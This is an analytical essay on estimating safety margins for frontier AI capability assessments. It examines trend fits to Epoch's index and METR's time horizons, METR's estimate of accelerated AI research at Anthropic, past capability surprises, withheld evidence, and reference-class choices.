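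WeirdML V2 was the only one of the four measures that showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in recent training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break in the trend reliably. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. An allowance for biology or persuasion that used the general index's growth rate could be too large or too small. Only the WeirdML result gives any indication of which, and it weakly favors too large.

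### Disputes about the time-horizon trend

People have argued more about the shape of the trend in METR's time horizons than in Epoch's index, partly because METR's early forecasts reached years ahead. If horizons double at regular intervals, their logarithm rises in a straight line. The main challenge has come from people who think the growth will level off.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art up to November 2025. METR had argued that any slowdown was far off, but the S-shaped curve put the inflection point, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

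That comparison favours the S-curve more than it should. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself rather than its logarithm, so the few longest horizons dominated the total error. They had fitted their curve to minimise this same error, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

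The paper's second model treats capability as the product of a base component and a reasoning component, each following its own S-curve. When one component levels off, rapid gains in the next can keep the product growing at what looks like an exponential rate, but growth slows if no new component arrives. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then falls below it. If this model is right, extrapolating the exponential trend assumes that another breakthrough will come in time.

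*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. It tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: linear (which means exponential growth in the horizon), quadratic, power-law and saturating. All four fitted about equally well. The model horizon reaches one month of human work in September 2028 on average with the linear shape, in November 2027 with the quadratic, and almost never with the saturating. A METR-affiliated commenter objected that data going back to 2019 would probably rule out some of the shapes. The reanalysis added the older models and still found almost no difference in fit, although the older data introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve handled well.

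A later release exceeded the ceiling implied by the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. An S-curve of this type is at half its maximum height at the inflection point. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that in January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The curve's height at its inflection point in June 2025 must have been below that, so its ceiling was below ten hours. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours.

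This was evidence against the curve but did not refute it, because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's next major update is stronger evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from METR's evaluations of public models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks far longer than those in the original suite and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. A plateau beginning in 2025 is therefore not credible for tasks whose results can be checked automatically. There has been less time to test the two-component model, because it diverges from the exponential only in July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is evidence against it too, though on a different scale.

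Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A growth allowance depends on how fast this ability is growing, which results from one point in time don't show.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the time-horizon scale itself, using flexible curves to relate the time people need for a task to its difficulty for AI across 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models that crossed the flat stretch would have seemed to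 improve faster than they did. This is reassuring for a developer whose model already has a ten-hour horizon, because each doubling there represents roughly the same improvement.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's more skilled testers tended to take the harder tasks, which no one can check from the public data. If they didn't, the growth part of an allowance is more reliable than the measurement to which a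 developer adds it.

A well-measured past trend can fail as a forecast within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra extrapolated from time horizons that had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because there were signs that the trend had recently sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Going from 5 hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings. If the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was right, 1.3 of those doublings had happened by early February. Cotra wrote in March that the forecast already felt "much too conservative".

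### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026, METR tried to measure a change in the rate of progress at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, most of which Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, and includes unreleased models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable choices in the analysis, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or that its models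 were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR concluded that the rate was around twice the historical one, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

These differences have a large effect on the allowance. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) cites a recent trend of about 29 points a year in METR's graph. Dividing by METR's central estimate of 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, or 7.6 every six months. Expected growth over the next six months is then 14.5 points at METR's central estimate, 8.4 at the lowest alternative estimate, 10.7 at the all-developer figure and 22 at the highest alternative. Analysts' choices about the same data therefore change the growth component by almost 14 points, before they add any margin for scatter.

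The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size because it affects what is likely to happen next. METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, better models may speed research up further, which would soon make even the new slope out of date. After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024. On this reading, each of the two leading companies had a single break at which its rate roughly doubled. OpenAI's came in 2024, with reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. OpenAI's models dominated the frontier after the first break, so the industry's acceleration was OpenAI's. This would mean that the frontier did not double its speed twice and is not now moving at four times its original rate. Anthropic may have been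 late in scaling up the training methods that reasoning models use.

Epoch's public scores fit the first part of this account quite well. Anthropic's best score rose at about 12 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, and at 13.5 points a year from then until Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so the rate did not double in 2024. The evidence for the later break is weaker. A line through Anthropic's next five company records, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, has a slope of 18.5 points a year, but its 95% interval runs from 4 to 33. Adding Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, but not the models released in between, raises the slope to 24.5 and narrows the interval to between 15 and 34. Most of the evidence for a doubling in the public data therefore depends on Claude Fable 5.2.

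A related objection is that Anthropic made one jump, at Mythos (a larger family of Claude models), and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone allow this reading, but argues that METR's internal data on unreleased models rule it out, and that the more recent of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit, but found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits well, or 1.69 times if the steeper slope begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available. dprkay also warns that the error bars are large enough that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match people's expectations.

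None of this refutes nostalgebraist, who accepts that the slope changed and disputes only the reason. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this leaves open the possibility that Anthropic caused it by moving existing compute to a more productive kind of training. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises METR's position as being that a mix of causes may have started the acceleration, but automation is probably the large majority of the reason why it continues. METR's reasons for the claim about automation are among the redacted material. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version.

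Outsiders have two explanations that fit the past equally well. If Anthropic's trend broke once, as OpenAI's did, a line fitted to its models since late 2025 may hold for another year or more, as the line through the reasoning records did. But if AI advances are now speeding up AI research, capability will outpace any straight line, and the allowance should grow with every assessment.

### How far back to look

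An analyst who suspects that the trend has changed can discard the older data, but this makes the estimated slope less precise. When records arrive at even intervals, discarding the older half multiplies the standard error of the slope by about 2.8, because the remaining data contain fewer observations and span a shorter period. Keeping the older data avoids this loss of precision, but if the trend has changed, the fitted line averages over periods with different rates.

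The table applies this to Epoch's scores. Each row gives a forecast of the frontier for 9 November 2026, based on data available in June. The longest window starts with GPT-4 and uses the 18 models that led the whole index. The other windows use only reasoning records.

| Records in the window | Slope (points a year) | Residual standard deviation | Forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, from March 2023 | 13.6 | 3.2 | 166.8 | 159–174 |
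| 13, from September 2024 | 14.2 | 1.2 | 167.9 | 165–171 |
| 6, from November 2025 | 17.4 | 0.8 | 170.3 | 166–174 |
| 4, from February 2026 | 18.6 | 1.0 | 171.0 | 160–182 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, so only the window with the narrowest interval clearly failed. The 18-record window's interval includes 174 because a single line fits the slow and fast periods poorly, and the large residuals widen the interval in both directions. Its lower end is 159, although the frontier had already reached 162.5 and a new record can't be lower than the old one. The four-record window has the same defect, but because it has too little data.

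An analyst would have had trouble justifying the six-record window in June, even though it now looks like a good compromise. Its slope of 17.4 has a 95% interval from about 13 to 22, which includes the longer series' slope of 14.2. A statistical test would not have detected a change, and an analyst who always trusted the latest six records would often mistake noise for a new trend. Choosing this window now because it would have worked relies on hindsight, as does the two-line model, which is fitted with the location of the break already known.

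The choice of fitting window makes even more difference for time horizons. In February 2026 *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog, compared METR's doubling times of 183 days for its whole record and 123 days for models since 2023 with the blog's own fits to state-of-the-art models, which gave 100 days since 2024 and 45 days for the last six months. Over a six-month assessment period, these imply growth by factors of 2.0, 2.8, 3.6 and 16. If the developer in the earlier example has a ten-hour model and a threshold at 40 hours, the first three keep a successor model below the threshold and the last puts it at 160 hours. Few people would plan around the 45-day figure, which rests on a handful of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with its very wide error band. But short windows are sometimes right. *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR, which had long put the doubling time at seven months,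 arrived at much faster estimates after adding longer tasks in early 2026, with horizons growing about tenfold a year compared with about threefold before 2024. The same post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) made up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

If progress speeds up, the frontier can exceed a safety margin before an analyst has enough new records to be sure of the change. Suppose the rate of progress doubles from 14.2 to 28.4 points a year the day after an analyst fits the 13-record line. The frontier will exceed a 3-point margin above that line in about two and a half months. If records keep arriving at the average pace so far, collecting six from the new period would take about nine months, and by then the frontier would be more than 10 points above the old line.

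An alternative is to accept that breaks will happen and make the allowance large enough to cover one. Calibrating that allowance requires estimates of how often breaks happen and how large they are. There were seven complete half-years from GPT-4's release to September 2026. If the arrival of reasoning models and the acceleration at Anthropic both count as breaks, two of the seven contained one. If the half-years are treated as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a break in a given half-year runs from 4% to 71%. At 4%, an allowance designed to fail 5% of the time could almost ignore breaks, but at 71%, most half-years would contain one.

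## Few recorded surprises and much withheld evidence

A good record of past failures would narrow that range, but there appears to be no public list of cases in which a model proved more capable than somebody had allowed for. The length of such a list would depend on what counts as a case, and developers hold much of the evidence needed to settle the doubtful ones.

### What counts as a surprise

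People often call an AI result surprising without having written down what they expected. For calibration, a surprise needs three parts:

- a dated prediction or assessment of a capability, with a stated margin;
- a later measurement of the same capability on the same scale;
- a gap between the two that is larger than the margin.

An exceedance is a surprise in which the prediction is a safety assessment and the margin is that assessment's allowance. Analysts have to set the margin before the measurement, because choosing it afterwards would let them include or exclude almost any case.

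Calculating a failure rate also requires counting the assessments that held, and it can be hard to establish that one did. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. When METR (2026) reviewed the report in May, it agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. METR was persuaded by evidence from after the release, namely its own evaluations and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. The assessment therefore counts as a success largely because about three months of use had produced nothing to contradict it.

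### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known candidate for a surprise is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that, through Project Glasswing, it first gave access to selected organisations to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a cyber version of the group's index. Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months.

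The later measurement is fairly solid. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. But the case lacks a prior prediction. Epoch published its trend line in June, when it already had the model's scores, and nobody seems to have published an earlier forecast on that scale with a margin.

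Whether Mythos Preview would have exceeded an allowance depends on the allowance's size. It would have exceeded an allowance of two months of unexpected progress, and so, on the central estimate, would OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of the trend (interval 1 to 5). Only Mythos Preview would have exceeded an allowance of six months, and even that is uncertain because its interval extends down to three months. There may have been no relevant allowance. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that the core threat models in Anthropic's August 2026 report cover misaligned AI, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, but not cyberattacks.

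An early internal checkpoint of the model, a copy saved partway through development, was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the version that Anthropic shared with partners in April was much stronger. Testers had run some of the benchmarks on the early version, which led some people to conclude that the model was nothing special. This is one of the few public cases that resemble the comparison an allowance makes between a measurement and what the model could do later.

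Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the April version with GPT-5.5 were also nearly saturated, meaning that both models scored close to the maximum. The gap became clear once researchers released harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A surprise is recorded only if some test is hard enough to reveal it. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". If measurement keeps getting harder, the number of recorded surprises could fall while the number of real ones rises.

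The evidence is weaker for finding new flaws than for exploiting known ones. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations. The number of reports exceeded its 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, received one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives from Mythos Preview. Epoch concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter.

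How surprising the model was also depends on what a forecaster knew. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend after accounting for the time elapsed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models, though that ability was effectively a break in itself. Anthropic knew the size of its next model in advance, and an outside forecaster who had also known it might have needed a smaller allowance.

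### Other candidates

One forecast fits the definition better. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This forecast had a date and a range, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic in November, about 2, was well above that range. But METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3, and the forecast was about the rate of progress, whereas an allowance is compared with a level. The result was also a surprise only to some people, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks before METR's report.

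| Candidate | Prediction beforehand | Later measurement | Gap beyond a margin stated beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | None with a margin | Epoch's index | No margin; far above an interval calculated afterwards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None with a margin | About fifteen cyber benchmarks | No margin; seven months ahead of a trend drawn afterwards |
| Speedup of AI progress in 2026 | Greenblatt's range, 1.15 to 1.3 | METR's estimate, about 2 | Probably, though METR did not rule out 1.3 |
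| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Epoch's growth rate, without an interval | Epoch's revised index | No margin; above an interval calculated afterwards |

Under the strict definition, the list has one debatable entry, which is not a safety assessment. There is therefore no documented case in which a stated capability allowance was exceeded. This is not evidence that allowances work, because developers have hardly ever stated one that a later measurement could contradict.

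### The rate implied by three events

If a more lenient regulator accepts intervals and trend lines that analysts worked out afterwards, there have been three surprises in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: o1, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2.

If surprises arrive independently at a constant average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval for the expected number in four years is 0.62 to 8.77. If the expected number were 0.62, the chance of seeing three or more would be 2.5%, and if it were 8.77, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be 2.5%. Dividing by four gives between 0.15 and 2.2 surprises a year, so the record fits one surprise every six and a half years about as well as one every five and a half months.

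| Surprises counted in four years | 95% interval for the yearly rate | Chance of at least one in the next six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.9 | 0% to 37% |
| 2 | 0.06 to 1.8 | 3% to 59% |
| 3 | 0.15 to 2.2 | 7% to 67% |
| 4 | 0.27 to 2.6 | 13% to 72% |

The count of surprises would be two if Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2 both resulted from a single acceleration at Anthropic, and four if GPT-5.5 also qualifies. The choice of count has a limited effect because all four intervals overlap heavily. Narrowing the interval to about a factor of two in each direction would require ten surprises, which at three every four years would not accumulate until about 2036.

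An allowance also depends on how large surprises are. At the rate of progress at the time, Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend, Mythos Preview seven months and o1 more than two years, though these figures come from two different scales. If the next surprise comes from the same distribution as these three, it has a one-in-four chance of being the largest yet, and the three cases put no limit on its size.

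### The evidence METR saw and could not publish

The public list is short partly because developers keep private the data that would lengthen it. METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 gives some idea of how much of this data there is. METR's staff worked with the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included training metrics, the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's metrics.

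The forecasts are especially relevant to calibration because a developer that predicts a model's scores before training it, and then measures them, records the first two parts of a surprise each time: the prediction and the result. If it also recorded an error range, it has all three. Anthropic may therefore already have a small calibration record, at least for the growth component, that nobody outside the company can use.

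The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any information that was not public. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny summarises METR's table of the material that METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together, so publishing it all would not necessarily have settled the matter.

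Outsiders normally know only a model's release date, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment is the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. A constant delay between the two dates would shift the whole trend without changing its slope. But at the 14.2 points a year fitted earlier, a delay two months longer for one model than for another moves its score by 2.4 points relative to the trend. That is about twice the typical distance between a record and the fitted line, so differences in this delay could explain some of the apparent scatter and some apparent surprises.

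Some models never get a release date. Anthropic's August report described one, "Model 2", that the company planned to use only in-house. Mowshowitz notes that it was 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, about a month of progress, but scored 62.8% against 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, so results on this test don't simply rise with each model. Still, an allowance in points of general capability could have missed most of the gain in the ability that the research threshold covers. Outsiders also can't add an AECI score to Epoch AI's public series, because Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks and has few links to the public data.

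### Two versions of the August report

The same report shows how publication can change an entry in a calibration record. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level named in its threshold for automated research.

METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate there of just under 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 on one leading indicator from figures in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considers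 it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

An analyst with only the public version would record an assessment below the threshold, with no stated uncertainty. If later evidence put the true figure at 2.1, that analyst would see a failed assessment, while an analyst with the private version would see a result within the range Anthropic already thought plausible. Withholding evidence can therefore make a result that insiders thought plausible look like a surprise, as well as hide real surprises.

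### Errors in estimates of training compute

Some forecasters try to improve on a trend over time by including the computing power used to train each model. Developers rarely disclose this, so forecasters estimate it from prices, hardware purchases and speed. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

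The errors may have been large. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion of the announcement, the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalls guessing 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov now considers a figure about four times lower, on roughly half as much hardware.

The effect on a fitted allowance depends on the pattern of the errors. If outsiders had overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, a fit on the logarithm of compute would keep its slope, and forecasts made with equally inflated estimates would be unaffected. Random errors, by contrast, flatten the slope. In a regression on log compute alone, the fitted slope is on average the true slope multiplied by

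σ² / (σ² + τ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values across models and τ is that of the errors. If the two are equal, which is possible for a group of frontier models of similar size, the analyst finds only half of the real effect of compute.

If an analyst's overestimate of physical compute grows over time, the analyst will credit hardware with progress that came from better algorithms. Suppose effective compute rose twelvefold over some period, and the analyst believes that physical compute rose sixfold. The analyst will conclude that better algorithms contributed a factor of 2. If physical compute only doubled, they contributed a factor of 6. Now suppose a chip shortage or an international agreement holds physical compute constant for the next period of the same length, while algorithms improve as before. The analyst expects effective compute to double, but it rises sixfold,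 which would use up the whole buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

Forecasters can't correct their data by dividing every old estimate by three or four, because the statement covers most of the 2026 models but not all. Nesov notes that it is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more. Those are the largest models, for which an allowance matters most.

### Why more published cases would not remove the bias

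If developers withheld cases at random, the public record would be small but fair, and it would become more accurate as it grew. But a developer usually knows the result before it decides what to publish. Let p be the true share of assessments that fail, and let r be the chance that a developer publishes a failure divided by the chance that it publishes a success. The share of failures among published cases is then

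pr / (pr + 1 − p).

If the true failure rate is 5% and developers are a quarter as likely to publish a failure as a success, the published rate is 1.3%. Collecting more published cases makes this worse in one respect, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong rate. With 13 failures in 1,000 published cases, the 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 2.2%, which excludes the true 5%.

The bias can also go the other way. Companies have commercial reasons to publicise a leap in ability, and a duty to warn people when the leap is dangerous. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with a programme to secure critical software, whereas a model that landed on trend would have attracted little attention. If surprises were three times as likely as ordinary results to become public, a true surprise rate of 5% would appear as 13.6%. Developers are probably more willing to publicise jumps in capability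 than failed assessments, so a public list that mixes the two could overstate or understate the rate of surprises.

An analyst who knows how many assessments are missing can put limits on the failure rate, even without knowing their results. Suppose developers made 20 assessments and published 14, of which one failed. If the six unpublished assessments all held, the failure rate was 1 in 20, or 5%, and if they all failed, it was 7 in 20, or 35%. That range is wide, but it requires no assumption about why the six are missing. Without the total of 20, the analyst can't set an upper limit below 100%.

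### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is partly a safety argument. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own work. If that is right, publishing the evidence needed to set a growth allowance could increase the growth that the allowance has to cover. Details of bottlenecks seem especially likely to have this effect, because a competitor could use them to decide where to direct its effort.

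Confidentiality also makes developers more willing to share. METR got more access from Anthropic than it had expected, and the private version of the August report was more open about uncertainty than the public one. A company that had to publish everything it showed a reviewer would probably show less and write more defensively. METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier Anthropic risk report, on sabotage by its models, and judged the redactions justified on balance.

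Outsiders can't check whether a redaction protects a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one without seeing what it covers. The argument for withholding evidence is much stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. Calibration needs a date, a predicted score, a margin and the eventual score, none of which would show a competitor how to train a model. A forecast of a future model's abilities could reveal a company's plans, but it loses most of its commercial value once the model is released, so developers could publish old forecasts after a delay.

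Developers also change their minds about what has to stay secret. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's, and noted that labs rarely share such data. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes loss curves as among the labs' most sensitive information. It also reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on overall capability. Both companies published the curves as part of a debate about how to limit the pace of AI development, so this disclosure too depended on the companies having a reason to make it.

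### Partial remedies

Outside review with access to confidential material is the main remedy in use, and its terms vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. That helps with selective disclosure, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

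METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information on recent trends in its progress. This partly addresses the problem of unreleased models. But according to URIBurner's summary of the exercise, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, any company could have withdrawn at any point with no public note. Readers therefore can't tell whether another developer took part and left after seeing its results.

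Reviewers also depend on the companies they review. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but according to Bot Mutiny, it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

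Regulators can demand evidence that reviewers have to negotiate for. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and argues that legislators should see METR's full report. In the EU, signatories to the Code of Practice already have to report their safety margins to the AI Office. The Office's confidentiality rules would presumably allow it to publish totals, such as how many assessments it had received, how many it could compare with a later measurement and how many had failed. If ten companies each reported two assessments a year, the Office would have 60 after three years, just over the 59 needed to base an allowance on the largest past error. These would not be independent, since the companies use similar methods and often improve at the same time. The Office would also need a later measurement for each assessment, which the Code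 does not require signatories to make.

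## Which past cases count as comparable

Sixty assessments from ten companies would be a sample of 60 only if a regulator could treat them all as comparable. The record today is much smaller, so an analyst who wants more cases has to take them from other developers, other forecasts or other technologies. Which of these the analyst chooses can change the allowance more than any later step in the calculation.

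### One case, many classes

An insurer estimating the chance that a 50-year-old woman will live to 80 can use the survival rate of all women her age, of smokers, of marathon runners or of residents of her town. She may belong to several of these groups, which have different survival rates, and nothing in the records determines which rate is hers. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears once people accept that a probability is always relative to a description. The chance of reaching 80 given that someone smokes, for example, is well defined, but the insurer still has to decide which description to act on.

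Anthropic's next model could be compared with earlier Anthropic models, with frontier models in general, with other subjects of forecasts, or with other new technologies. A common rule, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The closest match to the next model is the group of Anthropic models released since the company's apparent acceleration in late 2025. But a line through that group's five company records, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, could have a slope anywhere from 4 to 33 points a year. A wider class gives a more precise estimate, but that estimate may not apply to the next model.

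More analysis can't settle which past cases count as comparable. In an ideal class of comparable cases, every subgroup would have the same failure rate as the whole, so dividing it further would make no difference. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* points out that this must hold for every possible way of dividing the data, which nobody can verify with finite data. Statistical checks do help people who make many predictions. A bank with a million loans can check whether borrowers it gave a 5% chance of default do default about 5% of the time in each region and age group, but a developer with ten assessments has no subgroups large enough to check.

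### How transport planners read an uplift off a class

Transport planners have used reference classes for two decades, and a developer with a good reference class could use their method. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg 2004), written with the consultancy COWI for the British Department for Transport, compared the final costs of 252 completed projects with the estimates made at the decision to build. The overrun is the final cost minus the estimate, as a percentage of the estimate, and corresponds to the error C − M.

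To set the uplift, a planner sorts the overruns in a class and picks a percentile. Eighty per cent of the road projects overran by 32% or less, so a planner who accepts a one-in-five chance of exceeding the budget adds 32%.

| Class | Projects | Of which British | Uplift for 50% confidence | Uplift for 80% | Uplift for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 128 | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 | 3 | 40% | 57% | 68% |
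| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 4 | 23% | 55% | 83% |

A railway with an estimated cost of £300 million therefore needs a budget of £420 million for 50% confidence and £471 million for 80%. (The guidance gives £504 million for 80%, but that figure matches the 90% uplift.) Bridges and tunnels typically overrun by less than railways, but their 90% uplift is higher because their worst overruns are larger.

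The same procedure can be applied to the AI frontier's half-year gains on Epoch's index. The six gains since GPT-4 range from 0.0 to 10.1 points, with a median of about 6.7. A regulator who accepts 50% confidence would allow for 6.7 points of growth, and the most cautious allowance based on these gains is 10.1. The frontier later rose by 11.5 points in the five months to November 2026.

Much of the judgement in the transport guidance is about which class a project belongs to. A guided bus counts as a road project if it runs on wheels and as a rail project if it runs on tracks, so the uplift needed for an 80% chance of staying within budget is either 32% or 57%. Flyvbjerg put bicycle and park-and-ride facilities in the road class without enough data to test whether they belong there. Only three British rail cases were available, so Flyvbjerg added 43 foreign ones after a test found no significant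 difference between the two groups (p = 0.88).

That test had little chance of finding a difference. Even if British and foreign overruns had differed by one standard deviation, comparing three projects with 43 would have detected it only a little more than a third of the time. Flyvbjerg acknowledges the small number, but also argues for combining the groups because the contractors are international and the risks and institutions are similar. A test of whether Anthropic's few releases differ from everyone else's would have the same problem, so finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that they are alike.

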